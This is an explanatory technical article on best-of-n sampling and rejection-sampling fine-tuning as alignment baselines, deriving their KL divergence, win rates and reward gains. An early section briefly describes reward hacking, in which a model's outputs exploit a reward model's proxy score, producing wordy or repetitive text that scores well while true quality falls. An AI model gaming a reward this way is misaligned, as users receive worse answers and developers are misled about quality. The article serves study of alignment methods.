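# Best-of-n Sampling and Rejection-Sampling Fine-Tuning as Alignment Baselines

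## What best-of-n and rejection-sampling fine-tuning are

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's answers without changing the model. The system samples n independent responses to one prompt, a second program scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring response. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) samples and scores responses the same way, but the developer then keeps the high-scoring ones and trains the model to imitate them. Both methods serve as baselines in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to behave as people intend. A baseline is a simple method that more elaborate ones have to beat, and here the elaborate methods are mostly forms of reinforcement learning and preference optimization.

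### Policies, reward models and verifiers

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked. For any prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses y, written π(y | x), which the literature calls a "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. Two responses drawn from the same policy usually differ, so drawing more than one can help. A setting called temperature controls how much they differ.

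Alignment work usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which developers take a model trained on general text and train it further on good example answers. This starting model is the reference policy, π_ref. Researchers sample candidate answers from it and measure later drift against it.

Choosing among candidates takes a score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. A reward model turns such comparisons into numbers. Developers typically take a language model, replace its output layer with one that gives a single number r(x, y), and fit that number to human choices under the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

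P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If one leads by a point, it predicts that people will choose that one about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predictions. A score of 1.9 therefore means little without the scores of other responses to that prompt.

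Some tasks allow a stricter check by a verifier, which marks a response right or wrong, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing a final answer with a known one. This signal is less noisy than human preference. But correct answers may be rare, as Liu and colleagues note, and correctness doesn't cover tone, safety or much of what people mean by helpfulness.

A reward model is only an estimate of what people want. The proxy reward is the score being optimized, and the gold reward is the score that represents true quality in an experiment or proof. Overoptimization, also called reward hacking, occurs when more selection raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. The typical symptom is wordy or repetitive text that still gets a high proxy reward.

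### Win rate, KL divergence and the training objective

Almost every comparison of methods uses a win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which a judge prefers one policy's response to another's. Ties count as half a win, as in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which studied an OpenAI model that browses the web to answer questions.

The other number, the KL divergence, measures how far a policy has moved from the reference policy:

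KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], summed over all responses y

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the reference policy splits evenly between two answers and the new policy always gives the first. The divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the reference policy gave that answer only one time in a thousand, the divergence would be about 6.9 nats.

Most alignment training tries to maximize a combination of reward and drift:

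expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to the text on which the reward model was trained. The objective has an exact solution, exponential tilting, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Rescaling requires a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible for a real language model, so practical methods approximate the solution.

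Papers often compare the baselines with three of those methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) repeatedly samples responses, scores them and shifts the policy toward the better ones, limiting the size of each step and using a second network to estimate expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the second network and compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses sampled from the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on human comparisons, using a loss derived from the objective above, and needs no separate reward model.

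### The two procedures

Best-of-n has three steps:

1. Draw n independent responses to the prompt from the reference policy.
2. Score each response with the reward model or verifier.
3. Return the highest scorer and discard the rest.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning runs the same search over many prompts and adds training:

1. Assemble a set of prompts and a reward model or verifier.
2. Draw several responses to each prompt from the current model.
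3. Score the responses and keep the best one for each prompt, or every one that the verifier passes.
4. Fine-tune the model on the kept prompt-response pairs with the ordinary supervised loss.
5. If desired, return to step 2 with the new model.

In *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training, Lambert suggests typical settings for rejection-sampling fine-tuning of 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt and a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0. With too few responses, the selection is noisy.

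An invented example shows both procedures at work. The prompt is "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn?", and the model produces four candidates.

| Candidate | Response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | The green pigment fades. | 0.1 |
| B | Trees stop making chlorophyll, the green pigment, so other colours show. | 1.1 |
| C | As the days shorten, trees break down chlorophyll, the green pigment. Yellow pigments that were in the leaf all summer become visible. | 1.9 |
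| D | Leaves soak up yellow light from the low autumn sun and store it until they fall. | 0.6 |

Best-of-4 returns C. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model's scores imply about a 69% chance that a person would choose C over B. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning stores the prompt and C as a single training pair, and training then raises the probability of each token in C. The other three candidates are left out of the training data. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) lists this as a weakness of the method, because the model gets no signal about what was wrong with the answers it should avoid.

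The false candidate D scores higher than A, which is true but gives little detail. If the first two draws had been A and D, best-of-2 would have returned the false answer, because best-of-n picks the highest-scoring candidate even when the scores are wrong.

When the next person asks the same question, best-of-4 has to draw and score four new candidates, while the fine-tuned model draws one answer. That answer may not be as good as C, because a round of supervised training shifts the model's probabilities without exactly reproducing the selection. Best-of-n distillation aims to train a model so that a single sample from it has the same distribution as a best-of-n selection.

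Both procedures also depend on coverage, which is how much probability the reference policy gives to good responses. If each draw has probability p of being good, the probability that at least one of n draws is good is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is about 56% for p = 5% and n = 16, and it is zero for every n if p = 0.

Developers who fine-tune also choose whether to select responses separately for each prompt or across all prompts. *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, illustrates this with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the top response per prompt gives five training pairs, one for every prompt. Keeping the five highest-scoring responses overall gives two pairs for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best response scored only 0.6. The second rule favours easy prompts. It also compares scores across prompts, although the Bradley-Terry loss does not put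 scores for different prompts on a common scale.

### Where the name misleads

Classical rejection sampling, which Patel traces to von Neumann in 1951, solves a different problem: sampling from a target distribution p when one can only draw from another distribution q. It draws y from q and accepts it with probability p(y) / (M q(y)), where the constant M is large enough to keep this ratio at or below one everywhere. If it rejects y, it draws again. The accepted draws follow p exactly, and each acceptance takes M attempts on average.

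Suppose the target for the question about leaves were the exponentially tilted policy with β = 1, and suppose no response could score above 2.5. Classical rejection sampling would then accept a response with score r with probability exp(r − 2.5). It would accept candidate C 55% of the time, B 25%, D 15% and A 9%. It could accept all four, and with probability of about 26% it would accept none. Best-of-n always keeps exactly one candidate, chosen by comparison with the others in the batch, and nobody specifies a target distribution in advance. The name "rejection sampling" does fit one version of the fine-tuning procedure, in which a developer keeps every response that a verifier passes. This accepts correct answers with probability one and wrong ones with probability zero, which yields samples from the reference policy restricted to correct answers.

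The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Nakano and colleagues use "Rejection sampling (best-of-n)" to mean selection at inference, with no additional training. Lambert and Patel use "rejection sampling" for the pipeline that ends in fine-tuning, and Lambert describes best-of-n as that pipeline without its last step. His textbook chapter lists WebGPT among the users of rejection sampling, though the WebGPT team never trained on its selected answers. Some writers also use the abbreviation RFT for reinforcement fine-tuning. When a paper uses "best-of-n" or "rejection sampling", it helps to check whether the model's weights changed.

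### What makes them baselines

Suppose a team trains a policy with PPO and reports that people prefer its answers to those of the starting model. The gain might come from PPO, or it might come mostly from the reward model, in which case any sensible way of using the scores would have produced it. Comparing PPO with best-of-n separates these explanations because best-of-n uses the same reward model and almost nothing else. Any gain beyond best-of-n may be due to PPO.

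The small number of settings matters as much. Best-of-n has n and the sampling temperature, while PPO also has a learning rate, a KL coefficient, limits on step size and a second network to train. Nakano and colleagues note that best-of-n, unlike reinforcement learning, needs no hyperparameter tuning. When PPO loses a comparison, poor tuning is a reasonable suspicion, much more so than when best-of-n loses. Stiennon and colleagues point out that best-of-n is also invariant to monotonic transformations of the score. For example, doubling every score leaves the winner unchanged, whereas under the KL-penalized objective it has the same effect as halving β.

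Lambert argues that best-of-n, although a sampling technique, can still be compared with a trained model in some contexts, because the selected responses have their own distribution and researchers can measure its KL divergence from any other policy. The compute needed to generate responses is a harder problem for the comparison. Best-of-64 generates 64 responses for every one it delivers, while a model trained with PPO generates one. Even if the two match in quality, the difference in compute matters to a developer with millions of users. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a fairer comparison with PPO in this respect because the fine-tuned model also generates one response per prompt, though the method reintroduces some training settings.

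Lambert proposes fine-tuning one copy of the model on the highest-scoring responses and, as a control, another copy on responses picked at random from the same pool. If the first copy does no better than the second, then the reward model or the pool of responses provides no useful signal, and a comparison with PPO on that setup would be weak evidence about either method.

### Origins, and the evidence that bears on them

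Searching with a model and then training it on the results predates chatbots. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex. A slow tree search found strong moves, a neural network learned to imitate them, and the improved network guided the next search. Repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning follows the same loop but replaces the tree search with n draws and a scorer. Stiennon and colleagues applied best-of-n to summaries with a learned reward model in 2020, and WebGPT used it for long answers in 2021. Lambert lists Meta's Llama 2 chat models of 2023 among the later examples.

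Evidence about the two methods comes from several kinds of study, whose results sometimes disagree. Researchers can calculate exactly how far best-of-n moves a model, but their predictions about quality depend on assumptions about reward-model error that are hard to check in practice. In some experiments, a second reward model stands in for true quality, which lets researchers test very strong selection inexpensively, but its scores may differ from people's judgments. Human comparisons come closest to measuring true quality, but they are slow and noisy. Using language models as judges is less expensive but may add the models' own biases. Developers' reports describe what teams chose when building large systems, but seldom isolate one stage of a pipeline, and Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. Controlled training comparisons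 isolate the method by holding the starting model, prompts and scorer fixed, but a result for one model and task may not carry over to another. Researchers also measure how much computation each method needs for a given gain, which depends heavily on how many times the finished model will be used.

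## How far best-of-n moves a model: the exact distribution, KL divergence and win rate

Best-of-n sampling changes the reference policy's response distribution. If no two responses tie in reward, the new distribution has an exact form that depends only on n. Researchers can therefore calculate its KL divergence from the reference policy and its win rate directly, but they have to estimate both from samples for a model trained with PPO.

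### The distribution of the winning response

For a fixed prompt, we can replace each response's score with its quantile u, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. In the example about autumn leaves, candidate C would have u = 0.9 if 90% of the model's answers scored 1.9 or less. If we assume for now that two independent draws never have the same score, the quantile of a random response is uniform between 0 and 1, since a response has, by definition, a 30% chance of landing in the bottom 30%. Quantiles rank responses in the same order as scores, so best-of-n picks the same response using either.

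The problem is now to find the distribution of the largest of n uniform random numbers. The largest is below u only if all n numbers are, which has probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density:

n u^(n−1), for u between 0 and 1

The reference policy's density is 1 everywhere on this interval, so the same expression is the factor by which best-of-n multiplies each response's probability. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write the policy in this form:

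π_n(y | x) = n u^(n−1) π_ref(y | x)

With n = 4, the factor is 4 at the top of the ranking, 0.5 at the median and 0.004 at the tenth percentile. It equals 1 at u = 0.63, so only the top 37% of responses become more likely. With n = 64, only the top 6% do. The factor never exceeds n, which limits how much a mistakenly high score can raise the probability of any single response. If the reference policy gives a response with probability one in a million, best-of-64 returns it with probability at most 64 in a million, however high its reward.

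Exponential tilting multiplies probabilities by a factor that depends on the score itself, while the best-of-n factor depends only on rank. The best-of-n factor n u^(n−1) equals n exp((n − 1) log u), so the two methods agree when the score is a straight-line function of log u. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, without ties, the two agree exactly only in this case.

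### From the density to the KL divergence and win rate

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the multiplying factor over the responses that best-of-n returns:

KL = ∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) log(n u^(n−1)) du

= log n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) log u du

= log n − (n − 1)/n

In the last step, integration by parts gives u^n log u − u^n/n as the antiderivative of n u^(n−1) log u. This equals −1/n at u = 1 and approaches 0 as u approaches 0, so the remaining integral is −1/n.

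OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) gives a rough explanation for the log n term in the KL divergence. Taking the best of n draws is roughly like sampling from the top 1/n of the distribution. Sampling from exactly that slice would multiply its probabilities by n, giving a KL divergence of log n nats. But when n is large, the best of n draws falls outside the slice about 37% of the time, and the true KL divergence is nearly one nat lower.

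The win rate takes one line. A response at quantile u beats a fresh draw from the reference policy with probability u, so the win rate is the average quantile of the winner:

∫₀¹ u × n u^(n−1) du = n/(n + 1)

A counting argument gives the same win rate. Suppose we sample n + 1 responses from the reference policy, use n of them for best-of-n and keep the other as the reference response. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the reference response wins with probability 1/(n + 1) and best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1).

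KL divergence in nats is hard to picture, so the table below also gives the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that best-of-n moves from some responses to others. Mroueh (2024) derives this distance and several others in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate | Share of probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|
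| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 47% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 78% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 92% |
| 1000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% | 99.98% |

These win rates assume that the judge is the same reward model that picked the winner. A person may prefer best-of-64 to the reference policy much less often than 98.5% of the time, because the person and the reward model will disagree about some pairs. The KL column doesn't depend on the judge. It measures the change in the distribution, even if the scores are meaningless. The exception is a scorer that gives each draw a fresh random number, because the same text then gets a different score each time and selection leaves the reference distribution unchanged.

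The KL is also the same for every prompt, whereas under the KL-penalized objective a single β lets the model drift further on prompts whose scores vary more.

Each additional nat of KL divergence multiplies the required n by about 2.7. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws per prompt to reach 10 nats and about nine million to reach 15. In practice, best-of-n therefore stays within a few nats of the reference policy, even without a KL penalty.

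### When responses can repeat

Stiennon and colleagues, like many later researchers, treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation above assumed a continuous range of responses, but a language model chooses among discrete texts and can produce the same one twice.

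On the line from 0 to 1, each text occupies an interval as wide as its reference probability. Best-of-n returns the text whose interval contains the largest of the n uniform numbers. If that interval runs from a to b, the probability of returning the text is

b^n − a^n

The factor n u^(n−1) rises from left to right within the interval, but every point there represents the same text, so only the factor's average matters. Averaging removes some of the variation that the integral included in the KL. The true KL is therefore lower than the formula's value, and wide intervals account for most of the difference.

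Beirami and colleagues show how large the difference can become with a model that has just two possible outputs, each with probability one half. One output has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. Best-of-n returns the bad output only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2^n. The KL divergence is

log 2 − h(1/2^n), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

For n = 4, the true KL divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. For n = 64, the values are 0.69 and 3.17. The true value can never exceed log 2, because selection can at most raise the good output's probability from one half to 1, but the formula's value grows without limit. The win rate approaches 75% rather than 100%, because even when best-of-n always returns the good output, the reference policy also returns it half the time, and those ties count as half a win.

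The gap between the formula and the true KL depends on how often draws coincide. Beirami and colleagues prove that

gap ≤ 2n(n − 1) exp(−H₂), where H₂ = −log Σ π_ref(y | x)²

H₂ is the Rényi entropy of order 2, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability, and exp(−H₂) is the chance that two independent draws are identical. Since n draws contain n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the bound equals four times the expected number of matching pairs. The formula is almost exact if a batch almost never contains duplicates.

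A simpler version replaces exp(−H₂) with δ, the probability of the most likely response. This gives the rule of thumb that the formula is accurate when n²δ is far below 1. With n = 64 and no response more likely than one in a million, the gap is at most 0.008 nats. With n = 1000 and the same δ, the bound rises to 2 nats, but the true gap may be far smaller. In examples that Beirami and colleagues computed with L equally likely responses, the true KL stayed close to the formula until n was comparable to L, then levelled off at log L.

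### Which prompts the correction affects

Response length is the main thing to check when deciding whether the correction matters. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 200-token answer has a probability of about seven in ten billion, while a five-token answer has a probability of 59%. Gui and colleagues acknowledge the correction but argue that it hardly matters for open-ended text, because there are so many possible responses and each is so unlikely. Their argument is reasonable for essays and advice but fails for prompts with one obvious short answer.

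Beirami and colleagues tested this with the instruction-tuned, 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 on four prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. They used two artificial rewards, one that favored responses the model was more likely to generate and one that favored shorter responses. For "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about n = 20. They picked the prompts by hand, so the test shows that the gap occurs in a real model but not how common it is.

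Low temperature has a similar effect, because it concentrates probability on a few responses. At a temperature of zero every draw is identical, so best-of-n returns the same response for any n. Its KL divergence from the sampling distribution is then zero, but the formula still gives 3.17 nats for n = 64.

Right-or-wrong rewards cause ties even when all the texts differ. Mroueh extended the upper bound to this case, provided that selection doesn't change the relative probabilities of responses with equal scores. Breaking ties at random meets this condition. If a verifier passes 5% of the reference policy's answers, best-of-16 returns a correct answer 56% of the time, as in the earlier coverage example. Its true KL is 1.01 nats and its win rate as scored by the verifier is about 75%, while the formulas give 1.84 nats and 94%.

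Beirami and colleagues analyse a procedure that keeps drawing until a response passes a threshold. If a fraction w of draws pass, the procedure's KL divergence from the reference policy is exactly log(1/w), or 3.0 nats for w = 5%. Best-of-n with the same verifier approaches this value as n grows but never exceeds it. The same value applies to the training data in rejection-sampling fine-tuning when the developer keeps every passing response to a prompt, so generating more candidates adds examples without moving their distribution further from the reference policy.

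A graph of reward against KL that relies on the formula can overstate how far best-of-n drifted but can't understate it, so the real curve for best-of-n is at least as good as the one in the graph. By the same reasoning, n/(n + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate under the selecting reward. For very large n, the gap between this bound and the true win rate approaches half the reference probability of the best response.

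### Estimating the true KL

To calculate the exact KL for a real model, researchers would need the quantile interval of every possible response. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that requires only ε, the reference probability of the response that best-of-n returned. The estimate is

(1 − ε)^n × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)^n] × log{[1 − (1 − ε)^n]/ε}

The calculation assigns the returned response the top interval, of width ε, and treats everything below it as continuous. The result is close to log n − (n − 1)/n when nε is tiny and close to log(1/ε) when nε is large. The true KL also levels off at log(1/ε) once best-of-n nearly always returns the same text. For the two-output model at n = 4, the estimate is 0.50 nats, between the true value of 0.46 and the 0.64 given by log n − (n − 1)/n.

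ε generally changes from one batch to the next, so researchers have to average the estimate over many batches. The average can be unstable if a rare, high-scoring response turns up in some batches and not in others. Beirami and colleagues prove that the estimate never exceeds the old formula. They also conjecture that its average never falls below the true KL, which held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests.

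Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their scaled scores. As the scale increases, the highest scorer is picked almost every time and the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-n. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) gives an upper bound on the KL of soft best-of-n that requires only the scores. The bound is log n minus the entropy of the selection probabilities within each batch, averaged over batches. The paper also derives a lower bound that researchers can estimate by simulation, which lets them bracket the true value.

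Phan and colleagues tested their upper bound on a case with eight possible outputs, where they could compute the KL exactly, and the bound followed it closely. The KL was larger when the reward favoured outputs that were rare under the reference policy. Their bound captured this difference, which an earlier bound based only on the range of rewards could not. For ordinary best-of-n without ties, however, the entropy is zero and their bound is log n, which is nearly a nat looser than the simple formula at large n, so the method is more useful for the soft version.

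### How much the score rises

A win rate of 98.5% means that the winner is usually better, but how much better depends on how the reference policy's scores are distributed. In the standard case, the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the expected gain over an average response is σ times the expected maximum of n standard normal variables. That expected maximum has no simple general formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it up to n = 200 and gives approximations for larger n.

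An upper bound follows in a few lines, which *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables* sets out. Let M be the maximum of n standard normal variables z₁, …, z_n, and let t be any positive number. Because the exponential function curves upward, exp(t E[M]) is at most E[exp(tM)]. The largest of n positive terms is at most their sum, so this is in turn at most n exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives

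E[M] ≤ (log n)/t + t/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log n), where it equals √(2 log n). This bound has the correct growth rate, although the true value approaches it slowly.

Mroueh proves a more general limit that applies to every policy, however a developer obtained it. If the reference policy's scores have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, then

expected reward gain ≤ σ √(2 KL)

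The proof resembles the one above. It uses the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which states that for any positive λ, λ times the gain is at most the KL plus the logarithm of E[exp(λ(r − mean))] under the reference policy. That logarithm is λ²σ²/2 for Gaussian scores and no more than that for lighter tails. Dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(2 KL)/σ shows that the gain is at most σ√(2 KL). The argument does not depend on the training method, so for a given KL, only changing the spread of the reference policy's scores can change the limit.

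Substituting the KL formula for best-of-n gives the third column below. All the figures are in units of σ.

| n | Expected gain, Gaussian scores | Limit √(2 KL) | Simple bound √(2 log n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 2.35 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 2.88 |
| 1000 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 3.72 |
| 60,000 | 4.27 | 4.47 | 4.69 |

Best-of-n reaches between 91% and 96% of the limit in every row, an early sign that it uses its KL budget well.

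Reward model scores need not be Gaussian. For distributions with the same standard deviation, best-of-64 gains 1.68 standard deviations if scores are uniform, 2.34 if they are Gaussian and 3.74 if they are exponential, which gives them a long upper tail. Mroueh shows that tails somewhat heavier than a Gaussian's raise the square-root limit by adding a term proportional to the KL. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies tails to which the square-root limit does not apply. A long tail of high scores is useful only if those responses are as good as their scores indicate.

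OpenAI also describes a way to estimate the result of best-of-n without assuming any distribution. It uses one pool of scored responses for many values of n, averaging the best response's score over every subset of size n. The four answers about autumn leaves form six pairs. Candidate C scores highest in three of them, B in two, D in one and A in none, so the estimated score of best-of-2 is (3 × 1.9 + 2 × 1.1 + 0.6)/6, or about 1.42, compared with an average of 0.93 for all four answers. The same weights work for any second measure of the same responses, such as a gold reward, so researchers can trace true quality against n without drawing new samples for each n.

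Returns diminish because a new draw helps only if it beats the best so far. After n draws, the next one has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of doing that, which is 1/2 for the second draw and 1/65 for the 65th. With Gaussian scores, the improvements also get smaller because higher scores are increasingly rare. Going from one draw to two adds 0.56σ, while going from 32 to 64 adds 0.27σ and takes 32 extra draws instead of one. Doubling the gain of best-of-16 would take nearly 3,000 draws per prompt.

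## Whether best-of-n makes the best use of a KL budget

Best-of-4 sampling produces a policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 0.64 nats. Another policy with the same divergence might achieve a higher reward or win rate. Researchers can derive the best possible policy at each divergence and calculate how far best-of-n falls short of it. The size of the gap depends on whether they measure reward or win rate.

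### The best policy for a given KL

Exponential tilting gives the policy π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add to one. To see why no policy does better, take any policy π and write out its divergence from π_β:

KL(π ‖ π_β) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E_π[r]/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β)

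The left side is the usual training objective. On the right, the first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when π is π_β, so the tilted policy π_β is the unique maximizer.

The same policy solves the fixed-budget problem if β is chosen so that π_β uses the whole budget. A policy within the budget with a higher expected reward would also score higher on the training objective, which the identity rules out.

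*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) uses the identity to prove a converse. If a policy stays within the budget and its expected reward is within ε of the optimum, its KL divergence from π_β is at most ε/β. So any method that nearly matches the optimal reward within the budget must produce nearly the same distribution as π_β.

Because nobody can sample from π_β directly, the tilted policy is useful mainly as a standard of comparison.

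### Best-of-n optimizes a different reward

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at quantile u by n exp((n − 1) log u), which is an exponential tilt with log u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). So best-of-n is exactly the optimal policy for KL-regularized training if the reward is the log of each score's quantile. Best-of-4 corresponds to β = 1/3 and best-of-64 to β = 1/63. Without ties, no policy with the same KL has a higher average log u.

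This transformed reward is steep at the bottom of the ranking and almost flat at the top. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd adds 0.69, as much as moving from the median to the best response. Moving from the 98th to the 99th adds 0.01. Best-of-n therefore puts more weight on avoiding bad responses than on finding exceptional ones.

Gui and colleagues group best-of-n with the policies that most training methods target. Each of these policies multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a non-decreasing function of the reward, and they differ only in that function.

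### The comparison for win rate

The win rate is a policy's average quantile, so maximizing it means using u itself as the reward. By the argument above, the optimal policy has density

c exp(cu) / (exp(c) − 1), for u between 0 and 1

where a larger budget allows a larger c. The formulas that Gui and colleagues derive for its win rate W and its KL simplify to

W = 1/(1 − exp(−c)) − 1/c

KL = cW − log[(exp(c) − 1)/c]

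An 80% win rate requires c ≈ 4.80, which gives a KL of 3.84 − 3.22, or about 0.62 nats, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4. The table shows the same calculation for other values of n and includes the procedure that draws until a response passes a threshold. Beirami and colleagues show that if a fraction w of draws pass, this procedure has a win rate of 1 − w/2 and a KL of log(1/w).

| n | Win rate | KL of best-of-n | Lowest possible KL | KL of the threshold procedure |
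|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.1931 | 0.1726 | 0.4055 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.6363 | 0.6169 | 0.9163 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.8351 | 1.8332 | 2.1401 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.1745 | 3.1744 | 3.4812 |

For n = 16 and above, the lowest KL that achieves best-of-n's win rate is very nearly log(n + 1) − 1 nats, and best-of-n exceeds it by about 1/(2n²) nats. At equal KL, the win rate of best-of-2 is 0.9 percentage points below the optimal policy's, and that of best-of-4 is 0.4 points below. Gui and colleagues also report a gap of less than one point that is largest at n = 2. Some sensible ways of selecting responses are further from the optimum. The threshold procedure, for example, needs about 0.3 nats more than best-of-n at the larger win rates.

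The calculation assumes a continuous range of responses. Beirami and colleagues tested a model with only three possible responses, whose probabilities were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Best-of-n and the win-rate-optimal policies gave visibly different distributions, but their curves of win rate against KL nearly coincided.

This result also means that no method, including training, can beat best-of-n by more than about a point at the same KL when the selection reward is the judge. If a paper reports a trained policy five points ahead at equal KL, either the judge differs from the selection reward or one of the KL figures is wrong.

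Policies with equal win rates can still differ in how often they return very bad responses. At an 80% win rate, the optimal policy returns a response from the worst tenth of the ranking about once in 200 prompts, while best-of-4 does so once in 10,000. A developer who worries mainly about rare bad answers may find best-of-4 worth the extra 0.02 nats of KL divergence.

### The comparison for expected reward

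The case for best-of-n is weaker when the size of the reward matters. If the reference policy's scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, exponential tilting shifts their mean by σ²/β, leaves their spread unchanged and gives a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats. The gain is therefore σ√(2 KL), which equals Mroueh's upper limit. Best-of-n reached 91% to 96% of that limit in the earlier table, so it achieves the same share of the optimal policy's gain at the same KL.

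The extra KL, in nats, that best-of-n uses over the optimal policy for the same expected reward grows with n. Best-of-4 uses 0.64 nats, while the optimal policy needs 0.53 to match its expected reward. Best-of-64 uses 3.17 nats, while the optimal policy needs about 2.7.

Best-of-n uses the same KL on every prompt, which is right for win rate because quantiles have the same distribution on every prompt. For expected reward, it wastes some of the budget when scores vary more on some prompts than on others. Suppose scores are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half. With an average budget of 0.64 nats, the optimal policy raises expected reward by 2.52 on average, and best-of-4 raises it by 2.06, or 82% as much.

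Skewed rewards can do more damage. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible responses:

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Best-of-4 | Tilted policy with the same expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 0.016 | 75% | 32% | 55% |
| Middle | 0.164 | 20% | 50% | 21% |
| Top | 0.820 | 5% | 19% | 24% |

The last two columns show why best-of-4 uses KL less efficiently than the tilted policy. Best-of-4 more than doubles the probability of the middle response, which ranks above the bottom one but has only a slightly higher reward. The tilted policy barely changes the middle response's probability and puts the extra probability on the top response. Both policies have an expected reward of 0.239, but best-of-4 uses 0.42 nats and the tilted policy uses 0.21. At 0.42 nats, the tilted policy's expected reward would be about 0.32.

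Best-of-n cannot avoid this loss, because it uses only the ranking. Changing the top reward from 0.820 to 0.165 would not change its output distribution.

### What happens for long responses

Yang and colleagues prove that the two methods become equivalent in a certain limit, a result often cited as the theoretical reason that best-of-n performs well. The proof makes the simplifying assumptions that the model draws each of a response's m tokens independently from one fixed distribution and that the reward is a sum of separate token scores. It also requires the number of candidates to grow exponentially with response length, as n = exp(mδ), where δ is the KL budget per token.

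Under these assumptions, only the frequency of each token in a response affects its reward. A batch of exp(mδ) long responses will typically contain examples close to every mix of frequencies within δ nats per token of the reference policy, and almost none beyond that. Best-of-n picks the mix with the highest reward, which is also the mix that the tilted policy produces. The two methods therefore earn the same reward per token in the limit, and the converse result described earlier implies that their distributions are close:

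KL(best-of-n ‖ tilted policy) / m → 0 as m grows

Dividing by m makes this a weak form of closeness. A gap of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token response, more than the entire KL of best-of-64. The theorem also doesn't cover the case where n is fixed, at 16 for example, and responses get longer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows why n has to grow so fast in this setting. The average score of a long response is rarely far from its mean, so the number of draws needed to raise it by a fixed amount grows exponentially with the length.

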